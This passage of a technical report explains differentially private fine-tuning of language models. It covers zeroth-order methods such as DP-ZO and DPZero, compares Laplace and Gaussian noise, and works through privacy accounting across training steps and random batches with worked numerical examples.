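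*Private Fine-tuning of Large Language Models with Zeroth-order Optimization* (Tang, Panda and colleagues, 2024) presents DP-ZO, a private version of zeroth-order optimization.

1. The computer selects a random batch, as in DP-SGD.
2. The computer draws a random direction z, with one independent normal number for every trained parameter. This draw does not use the training data.
3. It moves the parameters a small distance φ along z, calculates the loss of each example in the batch, and then does the same at distance φ in the opposite direction.
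4. For each example it subtracts the second loss from the first and clips the difference to lie between −C and C.
5. It adds up the clipped differences and adds one draw of Laplace or Gaussian noise.
6. It divides the result by 2φ and by the expected batch size, multiplies by the learning rate, and moves the original parameters by that amount against the direction z.

Suppose the two-parameter model from before starts at (2, −1), with z = (1, −0.5), φ = 0.1 and C = 0.05, and the three loss differences are 0.09, −0.02 and 0.03. Clipping reduces the first to 0.05, so the sum is 0.06. Adding a noise draw of 0.02 makes it 0.08. Dividing by 2 × 0.1 × 3 gives 0.133, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the parameters move to about (1.987, −0.993).

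Only the sum of the differences depends on anybody's text. Anna's example can change this sum by at most C, and because the sum is a single number, its L1 and L2 sensitivities are both C. Everything else follows from the direction z, which an attacker may know. Tang and colleagues point out that a list of random seeds and step sizes is enough to reconstruct the fine-tuned model from the original one. For 10,000 steps, the list takes less than a megabyte.

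Noise is still necessary in zeroth-order training. Tang and colleagues ran an attack that guesses whether a planted example was in the training data, and scored it on a scale where 50 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. The attack scored 71.4 without noise and 55.6 with noise at ε = 4 and a positive δ.

### What happens to pure privacy

The main test used OPT-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, and 1,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages. The researchers trained the model with LoRA and scored its answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. The model scored 46.2 before this training and 86.9 after zeroth-order training without privacy.

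With Laplace noise and a pure guarantee, DP-ZO scored 73.5 at ε = 4 and 78.8 at ε = 15. DP-SGD with Laplace noise and ℓ1 clipping reached 47.3 over the same range, barely better than no training. It stayed below DP-ZO even at ε = 10,450, which offers no meaningful privacy in practice. Both methods used the same model, data and noise family, so Laplace noise alone does not explain DP-SGD's poor result.

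DP-ZO does much better with more data. With 5,000 examples instead of 1,000, each example enters a batch of the same size less often, so the Laplace scale can fall from 10.5·C to 2.5·C. With the larger dataset, DP-ZO scored 79.9 at a pure ε of 4.

DP-ZO is consistent with the lower bound, which applies to every pure method on its worst dataset. If a task required learning something different along each of 125 million directions, a method that tries one random direction per step would need very many steps, and each step uses up some of the privacy budget. DP-ZO works because fine-tuning a pretrained model seems to be much easier than that.

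In *DPZero*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) prove a theorem based on this idea for nearly the same algorithm, with Gaussian noise only. They measure a problem's difficulty by its effective rank r, which is roughly the total curvature of the loss over all directions divided by the largest curvature in any one direction. If the second-largest curvature is half the largest, the third-largest is a third of it, and so on, r is only about 19 for 125 million parameters. Under this kind of assumption, the error of their method grows as √r and only logarithmically with d. The error of ordinary gradient descent with Gaussian noise also grows as √r. Releasing one number therefore does not make Gaussian training less sensitive to dimension, and the gain is for Laplace noise and pure privacy.

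The error depends on where the designer adds the noise. If the designer first multiplies the loss difference by the random direction, then clips the resulting vector and adds noise to it, as DP-SGD would, the error grows as d·√r in Zhang and colleagues' analysis. *Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Methods for Scalable Large Language Model Finetuning* (2024) reports that with straightforward noise injection, the model failed to converge and its output was almost indistinguishable from random noise.

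Adding noise to the scalar alone removes a factor of √d, and lowering the clipping threshold removes another. If each example's gradient has length at most L, its loss can change along the random direction at a rate as high as L·√d, but only if the direction lines up with the gradient. The chance that the rate exceeds 10·L is below 0.00002 for any number of parameters. A threshold near L, with a logarithmic correction, therefore almost never clips anything.

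DPZero differs from DP-ZO in small ways. It draws its directions from a sphere instead of a normal distribution, which Tang and colleagues found made no difference on SQuAD, with scores of 82.32 and 82.28. It also uses a sensitivity of 2C instead of C. The larger value follows from defining neighbouring datasets by a swap, which can move a clipped difference from −C to C, though Tang and colleagues describe it as twice the necessary noise.

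### The cost of one direction at a time

Under (1, 10⁻⁵)-differential privacy, DP-ZO with Gaussian noise scored 82.3 on SQuAD with OPT-13B, and ordinary DP-SGD scored 82.1. DP-ZO took 75,000 steps, or about 30 hours of computing at the reported speeds, while DP-SGD took 200 steps, or about 4 hours. Results on Mistral-7B, a newer model, were also nearly equal, at 89.8 and 89.4.

DP-SGD gains more from additional data than DP-ZO does. Tang and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on QNLI at ε = 3. With 1,000 examples, DP-ZO reached 76.2% accuracy and DP-SGD 73.3%. With all 104,743 examples, DP-ZO reached 79.9% and DP-SGD 87.4%. Zeroth-order training without noise reached only 80.0% on the full data, so the training method, rather than privacy, limits DP-ZO's accuracy here.

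Zhang and colleagues report a similar pattern for the 355-million-parameter RoBERTa on six classification tasks. At ε = 6, privacy lowered the accuracy of zeroth-order training by at most 2.6 percentage points, compared with up to 9.5 for gradient-based methods. The drop was smaller partly because zeroth-order training was less accurate even without privacy. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, private zeroth-order training reached 67.4% and private gradient-based training 76.3%. On SST-2, zeroth-order training did better, with 92.2% against 91.6%.

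*PACZero* (2026), a more recent successor, releases even less per step because it reduces the loss differences to a single sign. It divides the data into overlapping or separate subsets, trains on one of them, and treats the choice of subset as the secret. It also replaces differential privacy with PAC privacy, which limits how well an attacker can infer the secret when the data come from a known random process. Its guarantee therefore does not cover the worst-case pair of neighbouring datasets and is not directly comparable with an ε from DP-ZO.

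### Laplace and Gaussian noise on the same single number

DP-ZO also allows a cleaner comparison of Gaussian and Laplace noise than DP-SGD does, because the clipping is identical for both. Tang and colleagues ran DP-ZO on SQuAD with each noise at δ = 10⁻⁵, for 75,000 steps with an average batch size of 16. The standard deviations in the table are multiples of C.

| ε | Gaussian, st. dev. | Laplace, st. dev. | Gaussian, F1 | Laplace, F1 |
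|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 43.6 | 80.1 | 77.6 |
| 1 | 16.4 | 23.1 | 82.3 | 80.5 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 83.9 | 82.9 |

At ε = 4, replacing Gaussian with Laplace noise lowers the score by about 1 point. Keeping the Laplace noise and requiring pure differential privacy (δ = 0) lowers it by more than 9 points, to 73.5. The pure run used only 2,000 steps, because under pure privacy the ε of every step adds to the total in full. For the same reason, the 75,000-step Laplace run in the middle row satisfies (1, 10⁻⁵)-differential privacy but has a much weaker pure guarantee of ε ≈ 76.

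For one release of a single number at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Gaussian noise needed 2.6 times the standard deviation of Laplace noise. DP-ZO also releases one number per step, under the same total ε and δ, but in the table Laplace noise needs about 1.4 times the standard deviation of Gaussian noise. Since both cases release one coordinate at a time, the reversal comes from the number of releases, which is 75,000 for DP-ZO.

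## How privacy losses add up over training steps

An attacker who sees several noisy releases from the same data can combine them. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer who pays for health care and therefore sees how many employees are receiving prenatal care. If the count rises on the day a new employee starts, the employer can guess that the new employee is pregnant. Adding fresh noise to each count hides the change, but this protection weakens as the counts accumulate, because the noise averages out. A composition rule gives the privacy guarantee for all the releases together, and a privacy accountant applies such rules to a whole training run.

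Suppose the clinic publishes its insomnia count 10,000 times, each time with fresh noise of standard deviation 100. The count stands in for the noisy sum at each training step, and Anna's record changes the count by 1 every time. In real training, random batches leave her text out of most steps, which lowers the privacy loss. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the total ε ranges from 4.4 to 489, depending partly on the type of noise but mostly on the composition rule.

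### Adding the largest possible losses

When the noise is independent, the probability of a whole sequence of outputs is the product of the separate probabilities. Because the privacy loss is a logarithm, the total loss is the sum of the losses of the single releases:

L = L₁ + L₂ + … + L_k.

Every composition rule starts from this sum. The rules differ in how much they retain about the distribution of each term.

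Basic composition uses only an upper limit on each release's privacy loss. If release j satisfies pure differential privacy with εⱼ, all k releases together satisfy it with ε₁ + … + ε_k. If the releases have positive δs, those add up too. Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 100 has b = 70.7, so each loss is at most 1/b = 0.0141, and the total over 10,000 releases is at most 141. Gaussian losses have no upper limit, so basic composition needs a pair (ε, δ) for each release. With δ = 10⁻⁹ per release, the total δ is 10⁻⁵, and the exact Gaussian curve gives ε = 0.049 per release, or 489 in total. Both totals are useless as guarantees, since even ε = 141 allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of e^141, or about 10^61.

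Under pure privacy (δ = 0), the bound of k/b on the total loss from k releases with Laplace noise of scale b cannot be improved. As with the coordinates of a vector, the loss reaches k/b if all k noise draws are positive, and the guarantee has to cover even that rare case. Keeping the total loss to ε therefore requires b = k/ε, or a standard deviation of √2·k/ε for each release.

Gaussian noise composes differently because the privacy loss from each release is normally distributed. The total loss over k independent releases is therefore also normal, with mean k/(2σ²) and variance k/σ². A single release with standard deviation σ/√k has exactly the same loss distribution. Similarly, an attacker with k noisy copies of the same count would average them, which divides the noise by √k. To keep the same guarantee over k releases as for one, the clinic must multiply σ by √k.

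With independent noise, the total privacy loss is the same whether k numbers are published together or one after another. The noise required at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ therefore has the same standard deviation as for k totals published at once, which is 3.73·√k for Gaussian noise and 1.41·k for Laplace noise under basic composition. Gaussian noise is smaller from seven releases onward.

### Why a step may depend on earlier results

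The noise in the clinic's counts is independent, and the true count stays the same. In DP-SGD, each step computes gradients at parameters that earlier noisy steps produced, but the privacy losses still add up. Anna's loss at step 500 compares how likely the noisy sum is with and without her text, given the same 499 earlier outputs. Those outputs determine the current parameters, so the two cases have the same parameters and differ only by her clipped gradient, whose size is at most C whatever the parameters are.

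*Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) proves the rule for two steps by first averaging over the second output while holding the first output fixed. This inner average has the same upper bound for every possible first output, so the bound can be factored out as a constant and the first step's average bounded separately. Repeating the argument covers any number of steps. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) proves a version for whole privacy curves, on the condition that each step meets its stated guarantee for every value of the earlier outputs.

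Each training step may depend on earlier steps only through their noisy results. van Dijk and Nguyen (2023), in *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy*, point out that ordinary training could update the parameters after each example and use them to compute the next gradient. If this happened within a batch before noise was added, one example's gradient would also alter the gradients after it, and the sum could change by more than the clipping threshold C. DP-SGD therefore computes all the gradients in a batch at the same parameters. C may change from step to step as long as the noise changes with it. If C is chosen using the training data, that choice must also be private.

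### Allowing for rare large losses

After 17 releases, the probability that all the Laplace draws are positive is already below 10⁻⁵. A guarantee with δ = 10⁻⁵ can ignore such an event. In 2010 Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan used this freedom to prove the advanced composition theorem. As Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021), in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, state it, k steps that each satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy together satisfy (ε′, kδ + δ′)-differential privacy for any δ′ above zero, with

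ε′ = ε·√(2k·ln(1/δ′)) + k·ε·(e^ε − 1).

The second term covers the average total loss, which grows in proportion to k but is only about k·ε² for small ε. The first term covers random deviations above that average, which grow with √k because positive and negative losses partly cancel.

Each of the 10,000 Laplace releases has ε = 0.0141, and the whole allowance can go to δ′. The two terms are then 6.8 and 2.0, so the total ε falls from 141 to 8.8. For the Gaussian, splitting the allowance evenly between δ′ and the releases gives δ′ = 5 × 10⁻⁶ and δ = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per release. Each release then has ε = 0.050, and the total ε is 51.

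This makes Laplace noise look almost six times as private as Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation. The difference arises because the theorem uses only the pair (0.050, 5 × 10⁻¹⁰). A mechanism with that guarantee could have losses of ±0.05 on almost every release, so the theorem's bound must cover that case. A single Gaussian loss has a standard deviation of only 0.01 and exceeds 0.05 less than once in a million releases. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, describe the same looseness in general terms. For k Gaussian releases, advanced composition gives an ε of order √k·ln(1/δ)/σ, while the correct order is √(k·ln(1/δ))/σ.

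Better theorems about (ε, δ) pairs cannot fully fix this, because even an optimal rule would start from only one point on each step's privacy curve. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath later found the best possible guarantee for repeating a step when only its (ε, δ) is known. For steps with different pairs, Murtagh and Vadhan showed that computing the best total exactly is #P-hard, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. Dong and colleagues recommend tracking the whole curve through all the steps and converting to a pair only at the end.

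### The moments accountant and Rényi privacy

To make DP-SGD practical, Abadi and colleagues introduced a tighter calculation called the moments accountant. It records the average of e^((α−1)L), where L is the privacy loss, for several values of α above 1. The larger α is, the more this average reflects rare large losses rather than typical ones. If the losses at different steps are independent, the average for the whole run is the product of the averages for each step, so their logarithms add up.

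Mironov turned this bookkeeping into a definition, Rényi differential privacy. With the average taken over outputs from the data that include Anna, the Rényi divergence of order α is

R(α) = ln(E[e^((α−1)L)]) / (α − 1).

For one number of sensitivity 1, the two noises have

R(α) = α/(2σ²) for Gaussian noise, and

R(α) = (1/(α−1)) · ln[ (α/(2α−1))·e^((α−1)/b) + ((α−1)/(2α−1))·e^(−α/b) ] for Laplace noise.

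After k identical steps the total is k·R(α). A standard tail bound then shows that the run satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with

ε = k·R(α) + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1).

This holds for every α, so the accountant computes ε at many values of α and keeps the smallest. Raising α shrinks the second term but increases the first.

The Gaussian curve is a straight line that rises without limit. The Laplace curve is almost straight at first when b is large, then bends and levels off at 1/b, the largest possible loss. As α goes to infinity, the formula for Laplace noise therefore reduces to basic composition, with a total of k/b and δ = 0. In the accountant's total, Laplace noise benefits from its bounded loss only if the best α is large enough to reach the flat part of the curve.

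In a run of 10,000 steps, the best α is far too small for the Laplace curve to get near its limit of 1/b. For Laplace noise with b = 70.7, the best α is about 4.4. If the curve kept its initial slope, it would reach the limit only at α = 2b, or about 141. At α = 4.4, it is almost indistinguishable from the curve for Gaussian noise with σ = 70.7.

Mironov also plotted bounds on the privacy loss from Laplace noise with b = 20 over up to 250 releases. Basic composition greatly overestimated the loss in all but a few settings. The Rényi bound calculated from the exact Laplace curve was tighter than every bound that used only the pure differential privacy guarantee.

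### Concentrated privacy and the running example

Bun and Steinke simplified the accounting by replacing the curve with one number. A mechanism satisfies ρ-zero-concentrated differential privacy if R(α) is at most ρ·α for every α above 1. They proved four results that are enough for a calculation by hand:

- Gaussian noise has ρ = Δ²/(2σ²), where Δ is the sensitivity.
- Any mechanism with a pure guarantee of ε has ρ at most ε²/2.
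- The values of ρ add up over releases.
- A total of ρ gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy with ε = ρ + 2·√(ρ·ln(1/δ)), for every positive δ.

Each of the 10,000 Gaussian releases with σ = 100 has ρ = 0.00005, so the total is 0.5 and the last formula gives ε = 0.5 + 4.8 = 5.3. For Laplace noise with the same standard deviation, the pure guarantee of 0.0141 gives ρ = 0.0001 per release and a total of 1, so ε = 1 + 6.8 = 7.8. Laplace noise has twice the ρ because b is smaller than the standard deviation by a factor of √2. Gaussian noise now has the smaller ε, whereas under advanced composition Laplace noise did.

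Concentrated privacy suits the Gaussian better than any other noise, and Bun and Steinke write that the definition "seems tailored to the Gaussian mechanism". Its limit on R(α) is a straight line through the origin, which the Gaussian matches exactly. The Laplace curve levels off because its privacy loss is bounded, but a straight line cannot capture this, so the accounting ignores the bound. This barely raises the computed ε over 10,000 steps but raises it considerably over a few releases. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives Laplace noise a smaller ε than basic composition only from about 24 releases.

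Converting to (ε, δ) also overstates the privacy loss of Gaussian noise, because the conversion uses a tail bound that is not exact. If the clinic calibrates its Gaussian noise to a total of (1, 10⁻⁵) with Bun and Steinke's formula, it needs a standard deviation of 4.90·√k instead of 3.73·√k. Gaussian noise then matches the standard deviation of Laplace noise under basic composition at about 12 releases instead of 7. The extra noise is unnecessary, but the privacy guarantee still holds.

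### Why many small losses look normal

Over 10,000 releases, the total Laplace loss behaves much like the sum of a long series of coin flips. With b = 70.7 and Anna in the data, the loss is +0.0141 in half of the releases and −0.0141 in another 49.3%. In the remaining 0.7%, the output falls between the two true counts and the loss lies between these values. The total has a mean of about 1 and a standard deviation of about 1.41, so its upper limit of 141 is about 99 standard deviations above the mean.

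By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small independent terms approaches a normal distribution, largely regardless of the distribution of each term. Dong and colleagues prove a version for privacy curves in terms of μ, the number that Gomez and colleagues recommend reporting. For Gaussian noise the rule is exact: steps with values μ₁, …, μ_k together have

μ = √(μ₁² + … + μ_k²).

For other noise, the combined privacy guarantee of many steps that each reveal little approaches Gaussian differential privacy with some parameter μ. With k identical steps, μ is approximately twice the average total privacy loss divided by the standard deviation of that loss. This gives √k/σ for Gaussian noise and, when b is large, √k/b for Laplace noise.

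In the clinic's example, μ is 1 for Gaussian noise and about 1.41 for Laplace noise. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the exact conversion gives ε = 4.4 for Gaussian noise and ε ≈ 6.6 for Laplace noise. The table lists the results for the same 10,000 releases.

| Composition rule | ε, Gaussian | ε, Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| Basic composition | 489 | 141 |
| Advanced composition | 51 | 8.8 |
| Concentrated privacy | 5.3 | 7.8 |
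| Normal distribution (exact for the Gaussian) | 4.4 | 6.6 |

The noise and the data are the same in every row. Someone who compared Gaussian and Laplace noise with the tools available in 2010 would have wrongly chosen Laplace for this task.

A long series of Laplace releases also leaks almost as much as any series of releases with the same pure guarantees can. Dong and colleagues show that if every step has a small pure guarantee ε and no other known property, the worst case approaches μ = √k·ε. Laplace noise with b = 1/ε approaches the same value. The attacker can exploit this leakage by counting how many outputs exceed 100.5, which separates the two datasets by 1.41 standard deviations, while averaging the outputs separates them by only 1.

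The next table again fixes the total at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ and gives the noise standard deviation that each release needs. In the middle column, Laplace noise is allowed the same δ as Gaussian noise.

| Releases | Laplace, δ = 0 | Laplace, δ = 10⁻⁵ | Gaussian, δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 3.73 |
| 10 | 14.1 | 14.0 | 11.8 |
| 100 | 141 | 52 | 37 |
| 10,000 | 14,142 | 527 | 373 |

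For ten releases, a positive δ barely helps Laplace noise. All ten draws are positive in about one run in a thousand, far more often than a δ of 10⁻⁵ allows. By 100 releases, the upper limit on the total privacy loss no longer matters. The ratio of the Laplace to the Gaussian standard deviation then settles at √2, so Laplace noise needs twice the variance. This explains the ratio of about 1.4 in DP-ZO's calibration. The √2 reflects the Fisher information of the two distributions, which measures how detectable a small shift is.

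A bounded privacy loss helps when there are few releases or when the guarantee must be pure (δ = 0). It gives almost no benefit in a training run with thousands of steps and a positive δ.

### Where the normal approximation fails

The total loss approaches a normal distribution much sooner in the middle than in the tail, and a δ of 10⁻⁵ depends on the tail. Dong and colleagues show that for 10,000 Laplace releases, the attacker's error rates differ from the normal prediction by at most about 0.0056. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but it is 560 times δ, which is too large to prove a guarantee at δ = 10⁻⁵. They also prove a sharper result for k identical steps with pure guarantees, where the error shrinks in proportion to 1/k. Their simulations suggest an error of around 0.1/k when μ = 1, which at 10,000 steps is still as large as δ.

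The normal approximation can overstate or understate the privacy loss. Dong and colleagues consider ten steps, each the worst possible mechanism with a pure guarantee of 1/√10, or about 0.316. The true total is (2.89, 0.001)-differential privacy. The approximation, with μ = 1, gives a δ of 0.0021 at ε = 2.89, so it overstates the loss. The real total cannot exceed 3.16, whereas the normal distribution has no upper limit. For a single Laplace release with b = 1, the approximation slightly understates the loss, giving a μ of 1 when the true value is 1.03.

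The normal approximation can have much larger errors when batches are random. *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) describes it as very accurate in the settings it studies, and especially suitable for training runs of tens of thousands of steps. Gopi and colleagues found that it significantly understated ε at a sampling rate of 0.001, a noise multiplier of 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁷. At this sampling rate, Anna's text enters about one batch in a thousand, so most of her losses are close to zero and a few are much larger. Their sum therefore has a longer upper tail than a normal distribution. Both findings can be right, because the accuracy depends on the sampling rate, the noise and δ as well as the number of steps.

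Understating ε is worse than overstating it, because an understated ε leaves the model with a weaker guarantee than its developer promises, while an overstated one leads the developer to add more noise than necessary. *Rejoinder* (2021), Dong and colleagues' later reply to commentators, suggests refining the analysis of the losses to sharpen the theorem, but an accountant can also avoid the approximation by computing the sum directly.

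### Computing the sum numerically

The distribution of a sum is the convolution of the distributions of its terms, and a computer can calculate it to any desired accuracy. Koskela and colleagues proposed doing this with the fast Fourier transform, a standard method for computing convolutions quickly. Gopi and colleagues made the calculation fast enough for long training runs.

1. It cuts off the extreme ends of the loss distribution for one step and divides the rest into narrow bins.
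2. It moves every loss to the centre of its bin, then shifts all the centres slightly so that the average loss stays the same.
3. It uses the Fourier transform to compute the distribution of the sum over all k steps.
4. It reads δ off that distribution for any chosen ε, and adds margins for the errors from the cutting and the binning.

The shift in the second step saves computing time because it preserves the average, so the rounding errors partly cancel. Their total grows with √k, rather than with k as it would if they all pointed the same way. The bins can therefore be about √k times as wide as in the earlier method. For k identical steps, the computing time grows roughly with √k, compared with k^1.5 before. In Gopi and colleagues' tests, the earlier software became unstable beyond 2,000 steps, but they say typical training runs take between 1,000 and 300,000.

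The method of Gopi and colleagues computes an upper and a lower bound on the true ε, and the two nearly coincide in their DP-SGD example. They also checked the method on the case where every example enters every batch. The exact answer in that case is a Gaussian curve with μ = √k/σ, and it lay between the computed bounds. Ordinary computer arithmetic limits the method, so the software accepts only δ above 10⁻¹⁰.

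In the test with a sampling rate of 0.001, the Rényi accountant significantly overstated ε. Because ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, a tighter calculation can allow many more steps. Gopi and colleagues point out that if better accounting lowers ε from 2 to 1, training can make four times as many passes through the data within the same privacy budget.

### Accountants that handle Laplace noise

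None of these methods requires Gaussian noise in principle. A Rényi accountant can use Mironov's formula for Laplace noise, and concentrated privacy covers it because Laplace noise gives a pure privacy guarantee. Gopi and colleagues' accountant needs only the distribution of the privacy loss for one step. Their paper gives that distribution for both Laplace and Gaussian noise, and a general rule for adapting it to random batches, although their experiments use DP-SGD with Gaussian noise. *Faster Privacy Accounting via Evolving Discretization* (2022) also relies on adding losses across steps.

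*Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (Rinberg, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) extended the numerical accountant to noises with density proportional to exp(−|x|^β/σ), a family that includes Laplace noise (β = 1) and Gaussian noise (β = 2). The extended accountant also handles random batches, and for DP-SGD it covers β from 1 to 2. It is meant for noises whose Rényi curve has no convenient formula, so that anyone proposing a new distribution can compute its privacy guarantee over many steps.

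These Laplace formulas describe the release of a single number, which is enough for the clinic's count or for DP-ZO. A full gradient is harder because independent Laplace noise, unlike Gaussian noise, can give gradients with the same ℓ2 norm different privacy loss distributions. Adding up the steps of DP-SGD with Laplace noise and ℓ2 clipping therefore requires first proving which gradient is the worst case.

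## Random batches and what they do to each noise

Anna's record was in all 10,000 of the clinic's counts, but in DP-SGD her text enters each batch only with probability q. At q = 1%, a run of 10,000 steps uses it about 100 times. An attacker who sees a suspicious output from one step has to consider that the step probably did not use her text. Random batches add to the protection from the noise, as long as nobody learns which examples each batch contained. Researchers call this effect amplification by sampling.

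### A mixture of shifted and unshifted noise

Suppose each step releases one number with sensitivity 1, and let x be the output minus what it would be without Anna's text and without noise. If her text is not in the dataset, x has the noise density p(x). If it is, x has density p(x) in the steps that leave her out and p(x − 1) in the steps that include her. The overall density is the mixture

(1 − q)·p(x) + q·p(x − 1).

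Let L be the privacy loss of an output from a step that is certain to use her text. Dividing the mixture by p(x) and taking the logarithm gives the loss of the sampled step:

ln(1 − q + q·e^L).

At a sampling rate of q = 1%, a privacy loss of 1 falls to 0.017, but a loss of 10 falls only to 5.4. Sampling shrinks small losses about a hundredfold but lowers large ones by no more than ln(1/q), which is about 4.6 here. This affects the choice of noise because only Laplace losses have an upper limit.

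If a step that uses Anna's text has a pure guarantee of ε, the largest possible loss of the sampled step is

ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)).

When δ is positive, the same formula holds for ε, and δ shrinks to qδ. Dong and colleagues show that applying the analysis of sampling to the whole privacy curve gives a tighter result than applying it to a single pair (ε, δ).

The pure formula explains why DP-ZO could lower its Laplace scale from 10.5·C to 2.5·C when it had five times as much data. At a scale of 10.5·C, e^ε − 1 is 0.1. With the larger dataset, q is one fifth as large, so e^ε − 1 can rise to 0.5, which corresponds to a scale of about 2.5·C.

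Under pure privacy, however, the attacker's uncertainty about the batches does not reduce the total ε over a whole run. For one pass through the data in T steps with q = 1/T, where a step that uses Anna's text has ε = 1, the total under independent sampling is T·ln(1 + (e − 1)/T), or about 1.72 for large T. A fixed order would use her text exactly once, for a total of 1. Independent sampling gives a higher total because it can put her text in several batches, and a pure guarantee has to cover the outputs that indicate this. A lower q still reduces the total, but only because training uses her text less often.

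### The sampled Gaussian

With a positive δ, sampling helps a great deal. *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism* (Mironov, Talwar and Zhang, 2019) first reduces a full gradient to a single number. For any choice of the other examples in the batch, Anna's clipped gradient shifts the sum by a vector of length at most C. Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction, so the axes can be rotated to put this shift along one coordinate. The other coordinates then have the same distribution with and without her text and can be ignored. With C = 1, this leaves the mixture above, for any number of parameters.

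For Rényi privacy, they prove that

R(α) ≤ 2q²α/σ²

if q is at most 1/5, σ is at least 4 and α is not too large. Without sampling, R(α) is α/(2σ²), so at q = 1% the bound is 2,500 times smaller. For 10,000 steps with σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it lowers ε from 432 to 2.5. The restriction on α, which is about 14 at most in this example, is necessary because a large α gives more weight to rare large losses, and sampling barely reduces those.

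Mironov and colleagues also give an exact calculation. For a whole number α, (α − 1)·R(α) is the logarithm of the sum, over k from 0 to α, of

(α choose k) · (1 − q)^(α−k) · q^k · M(k),

where M(k) = e^((k²−k)/(2σ²)). This gives ε = 1.26 for the same run. Mohammady and colleagues derive the same sum for Laplace noise on one coordinate, with

M(k) = (k·e^((k−1)/b) + (k−1)·e^(−k/b)) / (2k − 1).

A guarantee has to hold whether or not the true dataset includes Anna, and with sampling, the two directions of comparison can give different values of R(α). The sum gives only one of these values. Mironov and colleagues prove that it is always the larger one if the noise is symmetric around its centre, as Gaussian and Laplace noise are.

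### Many steps with a small sampling rate

A simple limit for small q shows how the shape of the noise matters. Let r be the ratio p(x − 1)/p(x), which is how many times as likely an output is in a step that uses Anna's text as in one that does not. Sampling turns this ratio into 1 + q(r − 1), and for small q its logarithm is approximately

q(r − 1) − q²(r − 1)²/2.

If Anna's text is absent, r averages exactly 1, so the first term averages zero. The average of (r − 1)² in that case, written χ², measures the distance between the noise and its shifted copy. Without her text, the loss has a mean of about −q²χ²/2 and a variance of about q²χ². If her text is in the data, the variance is nearly the same and the mean is +q²χ²/2.

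Over T steps, the means and the variances add up, and the total approaches a normal distribution with mean μ²/2 and variance μ², where

μ = q√(T·χ²).

A single Gaussian release with σ = 1/μ has exactly this loss distribution. *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* proves the limit for DP-SGD with Gaussian noise, and Dong and colleagues prove a version for general noise. Both proofs require q√T to approach a constant as T grows. Dong and colleagues' version has a different constant because it assumes fixed-size batches. As van Dijk and Nguyen explain, neighbouring datasets then differ by a swap, so the sensitivity is 2C.

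The average of r² is M(2), so χ² is M(2) − 1. For a gradient with ℓ2 norm 1, this gives

- e^(1/σ²) − 1 for Gaussian noise,
- (2e^(1/b) + e^(−2/b))/3 − 1 for Laplace noise if the gradient lies on one coordinate,
- e^(1/b²) − 1 for Laplace noise if the gradient is spread over very many coordinates.

The third formula follows from the second. When the noise is independent across coordinates, r is the product of the coordinate ratios, so 1 + χ² is also a product, with one factor per coordinate. A small shift gᵢ contributes a factor of about 1 + gᵢ²/b². If the squares of many small shifts add up to 1, the product approaches e^(1/b²).

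The table gives the values of these formulas when the noises have the same standard deviation s, so σ = s for Gaussian noise and b = s/√2 for Laplace noise. The values were calculated for this report and don't come from a published source.

| s | χ², Gaussian | χ², Laplace, one coordinate | χ², Laplace, spread-out gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 1.76 | 6.39 |
| 0.5 | 53.6 | 10.3 | 2,980 |

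When the noise is large, both Laplace values approach twice the Gaussian value, the same factor of two in variance as for the clinic's repeated counts. With less noise, the two Laplace columns diverge. On one coordinate, Laplace noise has the smaller χ² once s falls below about 0.98, and at s = 0.5 its χ² is about a fifth of the Gaussian's. This happens because the Laplace loss is limited. At s = 0.5, the ratio r never exceeds 17 for Laplace noise, but Gaussian noise sometimes produces far larger ratios, which sampling does little to reduce.

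A spread-out gradient removes this advantage. The privacy losses on its many coordinates add up to a nearly normal total, as if the noise were Gaussian with standard deviation b, which is only 0.71·s. No other gradient of the same ℓ2 norm has a larger χ², so by that measure the spread-out gradient is the worst case for Laplace noise with ℓ2 clipping.

The one-coordinate formula agrees with DP-ZO's calibration. At ε = 4, DP-ZO's Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 4.8·C. Laplace noise with the same χ² has a standard deviation of 6.5·C, the value Tang and colleagues used. The ratio is 1.35, slightly below √2.

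*Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* reports training runs on 60,000 images of handwritten digits with an average batch size of 256. With a noise multiplier of 1.3 and 15 passes through the data, the privacy parameter μ was 0.23 and accuracy was 95.0%. Laplace noise with the same standard deviation would give a μ of 0.26 if each gradient lay on one coordinate and 0.38 if it were spread across many coordinates. With a multiplier of 0.5 and 100 passes, accuracy rose to 98.0% and μ to 4.78. Laplace noise would then give a μ of 2.1 for gradients on one coordinate and 36 for spread-out gradients.

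Neither the 36 nor the χ² of 2,980 behind it should be taken literally. Half of that χ² comes from outputs that occur about once in 130 million steps if Anna's text is absent, and this run had about 23,000. The direction of the comparison is still right, because Gaussian noise always gives less privacy with a standard deviation of 0.71·s than with one of s. The limit is more useful for understanding a run than for certifying it. *Projection-Based Federated Learning on Compact Submanifolds with Geometry-Independent Differential Privacy* (2026) uses a limit of this kind only to summarise its guarantee, and sets the noise with a numerical accountant.

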